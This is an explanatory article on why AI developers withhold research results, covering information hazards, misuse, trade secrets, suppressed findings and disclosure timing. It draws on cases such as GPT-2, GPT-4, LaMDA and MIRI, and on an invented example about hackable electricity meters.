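# Withholding AI research breakthroughs out of caution: secrecy, hype and funding

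## What does it mean to withhold an AI result?

To withhold an artificial intelligence (AI) research result is to deliberately keep all or part of it from the public, sometimes including the fact that it exists. AI researchers have traditionally published most of what they find. Some developers now hold results back because they fear misuse, copying by competitors, or both. Every case known to outsiders is partial, because they know at least that the result exists. For example, in a joint statement of 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), two leading American AI developers, disclosed that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they would not publish their methods or the exact timelines of the discoveries.

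### The parts of a result

A result is a finding, a method, a proof or a demonstrated capability, as distinct from a model offered as a product. A company can sell a model to millions of people without disclosing something it has learned the model can do. It can also publish a result obtained with an unreleased model, which its staff use but the public cannot.

Suppose, to take an invented case, that a company trains a model to look for faults in the software of household electricity meters. In tests the model finds a way to cut off the supply remotely on nine of twelve common makes of meter. The company now has five things that it can disclose or keep back:

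1. that the result exists, i.e. that the company has found something serious about meters with the help of AI;
2. what the model can do: nine makes out of twelve, in under a day each, with no human help;
3. the evidence, which means the test records and the faults themselves;
4. the method, here a way of training the model against simulated meters;
5. the trained model and the code that runs it.

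*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) draws similar lines for whole AI systems. It separates access to the model from the components that let outsiders analyse its risks (training data, evaluation results) and those that let them rebuild it (a technical paper, training code, configuration settings). Developers may have different reasons for withholding each. Privacy and consent can count against releasing training data, while competition and misuse are reasons to keep back whatever makes copying easier. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) adds ideas for harmful uses to the things that can be withheld. A researcher can leave these out of an otherwise complete paper.

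The parts of a result cannot always be disclosed separately. In the meter case, the most convincing evidence is a list of working attacks, so the company cannot fully prove its claim without disclosing the dangerous part. Disclosing one thing can also reveal another. Solaiman mentions GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that outsiders could at first only query over the internet. They worked out the sizes of its versions from the answers, using a testing tool from the research collective EleutherAI.

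### From complete silence to full publication

The company can stop after any of the five disclosures, or make none, which gives six levels. Each level in the table includes everything above it.

| What the company makes public | What a rival AI developer learns | What a meter manufacturer (the defender) learns | What a householder learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, unless staff talk | Nothing, so the faults stay in place for others to find | Nothing |
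| That the result exists | AI can get somewhere with meters, so the work is worth funding | It should start looking, with no idea where | Something is wrong, of unknown size |
| What the model can do | A score to match, and a sense of how far behind it is | How urgent the search is | How bad things might be, on the company's word |
| The evidence | The claim is true, and the records may hint at the method | Which meters fail and what to repair | Outside experts can check the claim |
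| The method | How to build the same thing, given staff and computing power | How to test new meters before selling them | Little more, except through experts who can now explain and criticise the work |
| The model and code | Everything, at almost no cost | Everything, on the same day as any attacker | The same tool, if the householder can run it |

The rival benefits as soon as the company says anything. The manufacturer cannot repair anything until the evidence is released, and by then an attacker can read it too. Of the six options, announcing only that the result exists looks like the worst, because it alerts rivals and worries householders without telling the manufacturer what to repair.

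That judgement changes if the company talks to the manufacturer privately. The table covers only what everyone receives at the same time, but Ovadya and Whittlestone treat the content of a release, its timing and its distribution as separate choices. The company could give the manufacturer the full list of faults in March and give the public a single sentence in June. For models, Solaiman arranges the choices along a gradient: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable access and fully open. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) builds on her scheme and proposes that regulators, not developers, should administer the tiers.

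Developers do not move through these levels in order. Solaiman classes Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher as fully closed, although the public knew of both. Many "open" models are also partly withheld. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases, where "open" generally meant that anyone could download the weights, the numbers that training produces. None of the sixteen came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires, so outsiders could run the models but could not retrace how the developers had made them.

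A developer can keep control of evidence even after outsiders have seen it. According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what independent testers of their models could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. A householder who reads that "outside experts" have examined the meter result would want to know who had final approval of their report.

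Complete silence is the hardest level to study because outsiders cannot count the cases. Solaiman built her gradient from systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022, and she notes that at its far end only a select group within the developer knows that a system exists. Any estimate of how often developers withhold results is therefore a minimum, and the known cases may not be typical of the rest.

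### Information hazards

The danger that a cautious developer has in mind is usually called an information hazard, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Information Hazards* (2011). It is the risk that true information, if it spreads, will cause harm directly or enable someone to cause it. False claims can also do harm, but the definition doesn't cover them.

Several of Bostrom's subtypes fit the meter case. The list of faults is a data hazard, meaning specific details that an attacker could use directly. The idea that a model can break into meters is an idea hazard, because it may be all a capable group needs to get started. Bostrom observes that demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to repeat it. An attention hazard comes from pointing to something already public. Even if the faults had been in an obscure manual for years, a newspaper story about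 them would raise the risk, because attackers have many avenues to choose from and the story would narrow their search. Ovadya and Whittlestone add a product hazard, meaning software that people with little skill can immediately use for harm.

Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the effort may conclude that the secret is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a book he calls rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He catalogues information hazards but does not try to estimate how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. Calling something an information hazard therefore does not by itself justify withholding it.

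### Publication and announcement

Publishing a result means giving enough detail for others to check or reproduce it. Announcing it means telling the public that it exists, with or without that detail. Some writers use "publication" more loosely. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a set of recommendations from a coalition of companies and civil-society groups, counts journal papers, preprints, blog posts and open-source code as publication. Under the stricter definition the venue doesn't matter, so a blog post with working code is a publication, while a paper that omits everything needed to check it is closer to an announcement.

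Researchers can publish a result without publicising it. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) point out in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* that researchers already choose which results to promote, and to whom. The meter company could post a complete paper under a dull title and not contact journalists. Specialists might still find it, but householders almost certainly would not. That would reduce the attention hazard, but it would also reduce the pressure on manufacturers, and Whittlestone and Ovadya see a real conflict between these two effects. Their example is voice cloning, the imitation of a person's speech by software. Talking to the press about its criminal uses may give criminals ideas, yet telephone companies may do nothing about faked caller numbers until the public is worried.

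A result can also be announced without a paper. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Hammersley (2026), in *Frontier models, transparency and trust; a new golden age in research…for some?*, recounts that Alpöge announced it in a tweet during the football World Cup final, without a preprint, and that the tweet had more than 39 million views by 27 July. This works unusually well in mathematics, because a counterexample stated in full is its own evidence, wherever it appears, even if the mathematician doesn't disclose how the model found it. The meter company can't publish its evidence this way, because the short proof that others could check is itself an attack.

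How much AI companies publish depends heavily on what counts as publishing. A Chinese news report, *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"; 许, 2026), describes a study by the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis. His team examined all 317 AI companies that had been "unicorns", private firms worth over a billion dollars, between 1998 and 2025. More than half had never supplied the first or corresponding author of a paper or preprint. At OpenAI, which has about 4,500 employees, only eight people had five or more qualifying papers. The study left out blog posts and technical reports, where many of these companies put their research, so it is a better measure of their absence from the scientific literature than of their secrecy. Avijit Ghosh of the model-hosting company Hugging Face raised a similar objection, arguing that what matters is whether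 a company shares enough code, data or weights for others to verify the work.

An announcement without evidence also invites the suspicion of hype, which is promotion that claims more for a technology than the evidence supports. If the meter company announces only that it has found something too dangerous to describe, a householder cannot tell whether this is a frank warning or an advertisement, because both can use the same words. The consultancy Gartner popularised a related idea, the hype cycle, in which expectations of a new technology rise sharply, collapse into disappointment and then recover as people find steady uses for it. The cycle is a hypothesis about how opinion moves, and it does not show whether any single claim is true.

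### The early argument over openness

AI researchers were already in the habit of publishing openly when scholars began to ask whether this was wise. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) described most leading developers as highly but not completely open. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it on preprint servers, which are public websites for papers that have not yet passed peer review. They sometimes released the code as well. Bostrom attributed this openness partly to the labour market, since able young researchers want colleagues and future employers to see what they can do, and a company that forbids publication finds it harder to hire them. Universities, where much of the field's work took place, also had a strong culture of sharing.

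Bostrom knew of no earlier academic work that directly addressed whether openness in AI was desirable. His central concern was that developers who share their science and code may end up so close together in a race that each accepts more danger to finish first.

Misuse by outsiders became central to the argument in February 2018, when *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold findings for security reasons. The 26 authors pointed to computer security, where researchers keep a serious flaw quiet until the software's developers have had a chance to fix it. They listed options to investigate, including a risk assessment before publication and sharing only with trusted organisations, but proposed no fixed policy. They also noted that when AI researchers did withhold something, it was usually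 over intellectual property concerns, such as the fear that somebody else would get to the next result first. They warned that misuse should not become an excuse for commercially motivated secrecy, and said that anyone who withholds a result should give their reasons publicly.

Much of the field was moving toward openness. Whittlestone and Ovadya recall the 2018 backlash against *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a new journal that put its papers behind a paywall, and the growing number of conferences that required code and data with submissions. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing malicious uses, and the decision divided the research community. The Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI advised restricting access when misuse was highly probable and endangered public health or safety, but elsewhere asked that AI research remain open and accessible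 to all.

Whittlestone and Ovadya traced the quarrel to differing beliefs about the facts, without trying to settle it. People disagreed about whether misuse was a bigger danger than leaving AI in the hands of a few rich laboratories, and about whether withholding a result achieves anything if another group will soon release the same thing. They also disagreed about whether much more dangerous systems were coming soon, in which case it made sense to develop rules early. That last disagreement has narrowed a good deal now that researchers testing AI models have found weaknesses in internet cryptography.

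*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey, from the same autumn, of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 3,030 people contacted, 524 answered at least part of it. Some 59% agreed that institutions should discuss the ethical implications of work before publishing it, though only 20% agreed strongly. Views on sharing depended on which part of the result was in question. While 84% said researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% said the same of the trained model. The 17% response rate makes these numbers rough, but the gap is too wide to dismiss. When Anthropic and OpenAI kept back their methods in December 2026, they withheld the part that researchers in 2019 had most often said must always be shared.

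The first formal checks came from conferences. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the two conferences in the survey, required authors to submit a statement of their work's impact and rejected four papers on ethical grounds after advice from ethics reviewers. Conference reviewers can act only on submitted work, so they do not check results that a company announces on its own website or never mentions.

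## Why would a developer keep a powerful result quiet?

A company's managers usually decide whether to withhold a result. They may be afraid of what other people would do with it, or unsure that it works. They may also want to keep an advantage, avoid a lawsuit or spare the company embarrassment. Outsiders have to guess the reason because the silence is the same in each case, and most of the well-documented cases involve more than one motive.

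### Misuse and time for defenders

The simplest cautious reason is fear that somebody would use the result to do harm. OpenAI gave this reason in February 2019 when it held back GPT-2. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* describes the worry as mass production of deceptive, biased or abusive text. OpenAI released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Anthropic offers its Claude Mythos model only to approved organisations, partly because it also fears misuse.

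The risk of misuse can justify silence for as long as the result stays dangerous, but giving defenders time justifies it only until they finish their repairs. In the invented meter case, the company could keep quiet while manufacturers fixed their meters and then publish everything. When Anthropic and OpenAI announced cryptographic weaknesses in December 2026, publishing the method could have given it to attackers while people still relied on the affected systems. Giving defenders time is a poor reason for complete silence, because the developer has to tell them what to repair.

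### Fear of speeding up rivals

A developer may also keep a result quiet because other AI developers could use it to build something dangerous. In November 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies how to keep very capable AI systems acting as humans intend, stopped publishing most of its research, partly for this reason. Under the policy in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Axios called this the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to worries about openness.

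MIRI feared that a better theory of alignment might also show people how to make AI more powerful, and it used two examples from mathematics to explain. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with an upper and a lower bound, which lets a programmer guarantee a limit on the size of an error but makes no calculation faster. MIRI thought that if its insights turned out like that, it should spread them as widely as possible. But probability theory was central to discovering the methods that enable a computer to recognise a cat, though it doesn't enable this by itself. MIRI could not tell in advance which kind of insight it would have, and thought that finding out might take years.

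Some of MIRI's other reasons had little to do with danger. Researchers said they thought more freely at closed retreats, where they didn't have to consider the consequences of an idea before saying it aloud. Explaining half-formed ideas took time, and MIRI doubted that many outsiders wanted them. The institute expected secrecy to make recruitment and fundraising harder and to reduce the useful criticism it received. It also acknowledged that the longer it withheld a result, the more likely someone else was to find it.

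As far as outsiders know, MIRI never had a breakthrough to keep secret under the policy. At the end of 2020 it told its supporters that the closed research had made too little progress. In 2024 it turned to policy work and public outreach, which it had deliberately left to others in 2018. So little of the closed research ever came out that it is hard to say whether secrecy sped it up, as MIRI had predicted, or kept it from people who would have noticed its flaws.

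Anthropic had more to lose by waiting. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and kept it for safety research. *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) explains that Anthropic generally does not publish research on making models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. The company also tries to be careful about demonstrating what its best models can do, even when it doesn't publish a paper about them. By then it had begun to offer Claude to customers, reasoning that the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

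Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed releasing Claude because it worried that a release would start an arms race and leave too little time to build such systems safely. He thought the delay had probably given the world a few extra months, and that Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI as a result. He made the comments in a podcast interview that the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported in February 2026.

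Nobody can check the claim of a few months, because it depends on what OpenAI and Google would have done if Claude had appeared first. The commercial cost is easier to believe, though Anthropic can't have known in 2022 how big the market would become. Anthropic stopped holding Claude back soon after a competitor released first, which fits its stated motive, since there was no longer a race to prevent.

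Anthropic has since released models that lead the field, and in 2026 it amended a core safety principle. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at a research group critical of the industry, responded that the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used in its marketing, according to AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. Anthropic still gives the original reason for withholding things, as it did in November 2026 when it redacted parts of an assessment by the independent evaluator METR.

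### Doubt about the result

Sometimes a developer withholds a result because it doesn't trust what it has made. By 2020 the Google researchers Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer had a fluent chatbot, first called Meena and later LaMDA. They pushed Google to give outside researchers access, build the chatbot into its voice assistant and offer a public demonstration. According to Fox Business, executives turned them down several times, at least once because the program did not meet company standards for safety and fairness.

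Google made the result public but didn't let people outside the company try it until 2022, when it presented a limited public version. It had published a paper on Meena in 2020, and in May 2021 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, showed an audience prerecorded conversations in which LaMDA answered questions as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper airplane.

The doubts were reasonable. Tools built on LaMDA sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist. People in the business also remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had to withdraw in 2016 after users goaded it into expressing support for Hitler. In an April 2026 interview covered in PPC Land's *Sundar Pichai's candid take on AI, search latency and Google's $180bn bet*, Pichai said that the internal version had been "a lot more toxic" and that Google perhaps had a higher bar for quality than others.

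People who worked at Google also say executives feared that a bad demonstration would hurt the company's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of the nearly $283 billion that its parent company, Alphabet, earned in 2022. Jeff Dean, then head of Google AI, told staff that December that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the reputational risk, according to the magazine Entrepreneur. In Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, LaMDA's first product manager, Gaurav Nemade, blamed public relations concerns and the memory of Tay. A chatbot that insults people harms both them and Google, so Google had reason to withhold LaMDA out of both caution and self-interest.

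De Freitas and Shazeer left Google in late 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character Technologies. In February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. It said there was so much excitement that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. Google had improved the technology by then, but competition from ChatGPT explains the timing better. Shazeer later returned to help lead work on Bard's successor, Gemini. He left again in June 2026, this time for OpenAI, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

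### Trade secrets, copying and lawsuits

Google had described its chatbot without releasing it, whereas OpenAI began selling GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing how it was built. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives the model's test scores but omits its size, architecture, hardware, training data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told the technology site The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason for the time being, and that safety would become more important later.

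A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. How much a company loses by publishing depends on how easily others can copy the idea. It has more reason to hide a technique that needs little computing power and that any rival could adopt in a week than a method that only a giant data centre could run. Much of what OpenAI withheld about GPT-4 would have helped other companies imitate it, and Sutskever mentioned that many of them wanted to.

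OpenAI may also have had a legal reason to leave the training data out of the report. Language models learn from text taken from the web, much of it under copyright, and copyright owners could use a list of sources as evidence. When The Verge asked whether this was a reason, Sutskever replied that training data was a form of technology, and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the model's size. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material. The New York Times sued OpenAI over the use of its articles that December, so the legal risk was real, whether or not it influenced the report.

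OpenAI had said it planned to share further details with outside parties who could advise it on the trade-off between secrecy and scientific value. In August 2025 it published the architecture of gpt-oss, two models whose weights anyone could download, but it had still not published a comparable account of GPT-4. By then people could freely download models stronger than GPT-4, which makes misuse a weak reason for continued silence, whereas legal risk does not fade in the same way as a model ages.

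In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month delay for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI, so that competitors would not benefit from them. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research elsewhere.

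The fixed six-month delay suggests a commercial motive. It gives the developer a useful lead over competitors, but it doesn't make a dangerous method safe unless somebody uses the time to prepare.

DeepMind may have lost some of its researchers because of its tighter publication rules. Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired only two for each one who left. Its share of such hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the tighter rules.

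But secrecy is probably not the main cause. A quarter of the people who left in the most recent year went to Anthropic, more than to any other company, and Anthropic has its own policy against publishing capabilities research. Current and former staff told Nolan about large pay offers, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Several also disliked the shift from open-ended science to work on Gemini.

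The rules also didn't give Google a lasting lead. Gemini 3 outperformed all its rivals in late 2025, but by August 2026 Google's models had fallen behind the best American ones, according to Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026).

### Unflattering findings

Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the researchers who described DeepMind's rules also said the lab had held back work in which Google's models performed worse and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Publishing a poor test score would do little to help a competitor build a model, but it might help customers decide which model to use.

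In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher at Google, said the company had fired her for refusing to retract a paper on the risks of programs like LaMDA and then complaining to colleagues. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough. The dispute had made the paper famous by the time Gebru and several co-authors published it the following March.

OpenAI faced a similar accusation in December 2025 over its research on AI and the economy. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarises an investigation by the magazine WIRED. The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI that September, writing in a farewell message that its economic research team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". Anonymous sources said that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work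 on harms such as job losses, and preferred favourable findings such as its estimate that AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day. Miles Brundage, lead author of the 2018 report that warned against commercially motivated secrecy, left OpenAI as head of policy research in October 2024, saying that it had become hard to publish on every topic that seemed important.

OpenAI denied suppressing anything and said it had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should talk about hard subjects. But he added that people expect OpenAI to take responsibility for the outcomes because it is itself putting AI into the world. That expectation could be a reason to study job losses more closely, or to say little about them until the company has a remedy to offer.

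Cunningham now works at METR, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI in a Bad Light*. OpenAI has published a lot about jobs since then. In April 2026, *The AI Jobs Transition Framework* set out a way to identify which occupations will come under pressure first. Morningstar's *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated* presented the framework's main finding as reassuring: 18% of US jobs are at relatively higher risk in the near term, and most of those are more likely to change or grow than to disappear. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets.

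These reports don't answer the accusation, which was about findings that stayed inside the company. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) is a better reply, because it came with data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. Outside researchers can use the data to reach conclusions OpenAI might dislike, at least about the activities it chose to measure. OpenAI also brings in economists part-time to lead their own work.

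### Safety as a pretext

If danger is an accepted reason for silence, people with something to hide can claim it too. Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) makes this objection, although the institute favours stricter review of risky papers. If researchers find that a model is risky, and the publisher has a conflict of interest involving the model's investors, those investors could keep the finding out of print, describe this as one of several "alternative release strategies", and avoid blame for censorship. The institute also fears that reviewers could exaggerate the harm in work by people from marginalised groups. It adds that if researchers can't learn the real effects of a system, some may try to recreate it without proper controls.

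The objection is hard to answer because outsiders would have to see the result to judge the danger. The institute's remedy is a public list of rejected papers, with the reason for each rejection. A conference could probably publish such a list, but a company that had found a way to hack electricity meters could not, since any entry informative enough to be useful would tell attackers where to look.

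The institute shows that people could misuse safety in this way, but it doesn't document anyone who had. In the cases of unflattering findings above, the companies did not cite danger. Google said Gebru's paper lacked rigour, and OpenAI denied suppressing anything. The GPT-4 report is closer to an example, because it gives both safety and competition as reasons for a single omission, and a reader cannot tell how much OpenAI would have published if safety had been the only concern.

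### Signs of caution and of self-interest

Outsiders can't observe a motive, but they can often see what a developer does with a result while keeping quiet about it.

| What the developer held back | Did it use or sell the result in the meantime? | What ended the silence? |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research after 2018 | Used it internally, with nothing to sell | Little has come out |
| Public access to LaMDA | Tested it internally but did not sell it | A limited trial in 2022, then competition from ChatGPT |
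| The early Claude model | Used it for safety research but did not sell it | Competitors' releases |
| Technical details of GPT-4 | Sold the model from the start | Nothing, as of August 2025 |
| DeepMind's sensitive papers | Could use the methods in Gemini at once | A fixed six-month delay |
| OpenAI's alleged findings on job losses | Continued to sell the products in question | Unclear, since OpenAI denies withholding them |

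Giving up revenue is the most informative sign of caution, because it is expensive to fake. By this measure, withholding the early Claude looks like caution, while leaving details out of the GPT-4 report looks much more like business. The measure is not enough on its own, since Google gave up a new product by holding back LaMDA, partly to protect a far more profitable one. A result that speeds up a company's own research also benefits the company without being sold, so outsiders would need to know whether the developer had stopped using it internally too.

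Comparing the stated danger with what was withheld can also help explain a developer's motive. A developer worried about misuse would normally withhold the method and publish the warning. If it sells the product and withholds evidence of harm, fear of misuse by others is a poor explanation. Similarly, a laboratory that publishes its good test scores but withholds its bad ones can't be worried about publishing test scores in general.

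A developer that withholds a result out of caution usually has a reason to tell somebody about it, such as a manufacturer, a government or an independent reviewer. The silence should also end at some point, such as when manufacturers finish their repairs, researchers complete their tests, or a competitor releases something equivalent. If the developer names this point in advance, outsiders can hold it to that commitment. A developer protecting a trade secret, by contrast, has a reason to stay quiet for as long as the secret makes money.

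Some cases remain ambiguous even with this information. When Anthropic declines to publish its capabilities research, it avoids speeding up the whole field and also keeps its competitors behind, and either reason would lead it to the same decision.

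## When does secrecy reduce harm?

Withholding a result, even out of caution, reduces harm only if attackers would otherwise learn something they can use, and it may also keep defenders from learning it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the conditions that determine which effect is larger. It was a response to the GPT-2 dispute, in which both sides used arguments from computer security. OpenAI described its staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the security researchers' term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling everyone else. Critics replied with other arguments from that field, such as that attackers would build their own version anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that what holds for software flaws also holds for AI research.

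Their analysis mainly covers deliberate misuse. It leaves out the general benefits of open science, which may justify publishing a result even when it helps attackers more than defenders.

### Who can use the knowledge

Publishing a result does little damage if attackers would soon have discovered it themselves or got it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession, and warn against judging it by the most capable attacker alone. An intelligence agency could probably find the faults in the invented electricity meters on its own, but most criminals could not, so publication would help them a great deal.

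Attackers also need to notice the publication, understand it and have whatever else the attack requires. The people who gain most are therefore those skilled enough to apply the result but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls into this zone depends on what the company publishes. A technical description of the meter faults would help a competent criminal gang. Ready-made attack code would also help a teenager who couldn't follow the description, and an original insight might help even the intelligence agency.

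Defenders, like attackers, benefit from a report only if it tells them something new and they can understand it, so a manufacturer that already knows about the faults gains nothing. Shevlane and Dafoe also ask how many more people would start working on a repair, whether a repair is possible, and how easily it could reach everyone at risk. Knowledge meant for one side can also help the other. If researchers publish a program that detects AI-written news stories, forgers can run their own stories through it and send out only those that pass.

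### Harms with and without a patch

The case for publication is strongest for software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many devices install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, since finding a bug is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. Once the software maker has had time to prepare the patch, publication usually helps defenders more than attackers.

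Locks are harder to fix than software. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only simple and complete fix he could offer was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Publishing such a flaw was normal in his field, computer security, but locksmiths called him irresponsible.

For some harms, publishing research does little to help defenders because there is hardly any defence to improve. Shevlane and Dafoe consider what would have happened if scientists had published details of uranium enrichment in the 1960s. India and Pakistan would have been better able to destroy each other's cities, but the details would not have helped either country build better bunkers.

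The meter faults could resemble either the software flaw or the locks. A few weeks of silence may be enough if manufacturers can update the meters over a network, but the company may have to stay quiet for years if an engineer has to visit every house.

Shevlane and Dafoe expected the weaknesses exploited by AI misuse to be hard to fix because many of them are ordinary social habits. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone. This worked because people recognise one another by voice, a habit that no software patch can change. Software might detect fake voices, but it could require monitoring telephone calls and would sometimes flag genuine speakers. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse more than it prevented it in a significant fraction of cases, and that this would happen more often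 than in computer security.

That conclusion fits AI that imitates people better than AI that finds software flaws. A developer with a flaw-finding model has both a list of flaws and a method for finding more. The list becomes almost harmless once manufacturers have fixed the flaws, but attackers could use the method on any software that nobody has checked yet. Defenders could also use it to check their products before selling them, so the case for withholding the method depends on whether attackers or defenders would check more software first.

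### How long a secret lasts

Secrecy also stops working when somebody else finds the result. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a widely used encryption library, went unnoticed for about two years before Google and a Finnish security company separately discovered it within a few days of each other. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined more than 2,600 software flaws and found that more than one party had independently reported 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for the Android operating system. The true rates are probably higher, because an attacker who finds a flaw has no reason to report it.

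A simple model shows how rediscovery limits secrecy. Suppose rivals rediscover results at a constant rate, taking six months on average. The probability that a secret survives for *t* months is then e^(−t/6), which is about 51% after four months and 14% after twelve.

If several groups search independently, their rates of rediscovery add up. Four groups that would each take six months on average will make the first rediscovery in a month and a half on average. Whether secrecy reduces harm depends on how these times compare with the time defenders need.

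| Time defenders need | Chance that the secret lasts, with one rival group | Chance that it lasts, with four rival groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 85% | 51% |
| 3 months | 61% | 14% |
| 12 months | 14% | 0.03% |

A secret that probably won't last can still be worth keeping. Suppose repairs take twelve months and attacks begin as soon as anyone else learns of the result. If the company publishes at once, users are in danger for all twelve months. If it tells only the manufacturers, and there is one rival group, secrecy protects users for an average of 5.2 months and leaves them in danger for the other 6.8. Publishing at once is then better only if publicity cuts the repair time to less than 6.8 months. With four rival groups, secrecy protects users for only a month and a half on average, so publishing at once is better if publicity shortens repairs by more than that.

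AI has already shortened the time it takes for a second person to find the same security flaw in software. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on a security mailing list, the Linux developer Greg KH (2026) reported that different groups were sending in the same flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix. In the same discussion, Bagnall (2026) estimated that maybe a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, were reported more than once. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, by the programmer Jeff Kaufman (writing as jefftk), describes a Linux flaw that a second researcher reported nine hours after the first. Security researchers have often promised software makers to keep a flaw secret for 90 days, which is called an embargo. Kaufman argues that this made sense when nobody else was likely to find the flaw in that time, but that long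 embargoes can now increase the risk.

More people are searching for flaws, and they are searching in similar ways. Another contributor to the mailing list advised developers to assume that a language model will give similar results to anyone who asks it a similar question. If so, a flaw that one person finds using a public language model is especially easy for others to find, and the model that assumes groups search independently overstates the benefit of secrecy.

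A result from an unreleased model may be safer at first because rivals don't have the model. The danger rises abruptly when they train one as good, which can happen quickly. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found their cryptographic weaknesses within the same few months. They expect to finish replacing the vulnerable cryptography in their own systems in the first half of 2027.

According to Bagnall, one reason to keep coordinating repairs even if embargoes become shorter is that language models also make it easier to work out an attack from a patch or an announcement. A manufacturer that repairs its meters a week before its competitors could therefore leave its competitors' customers open to attack.

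Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers shouldn't publish something harmful merely because another group is about to, since every group could make the same excuse. They advise each group to ask which decision it would want the whole field to make. This is reasonable advice about whether to publish, but a manufacturer planning its repairs still has to consider what other research groups will do.

### When any one holder can publish

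Each rediscovery also adds somebody who can make the result public. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this can make a harmful disclosure likely even if everyone involved means well. In their model, several people can each act alone, and each does so only if they think it would benefit everyone. Their estimates of the benefit contain random errors. Even if most of them see that acting would do harm, the person with the most favourable estimate may still act.

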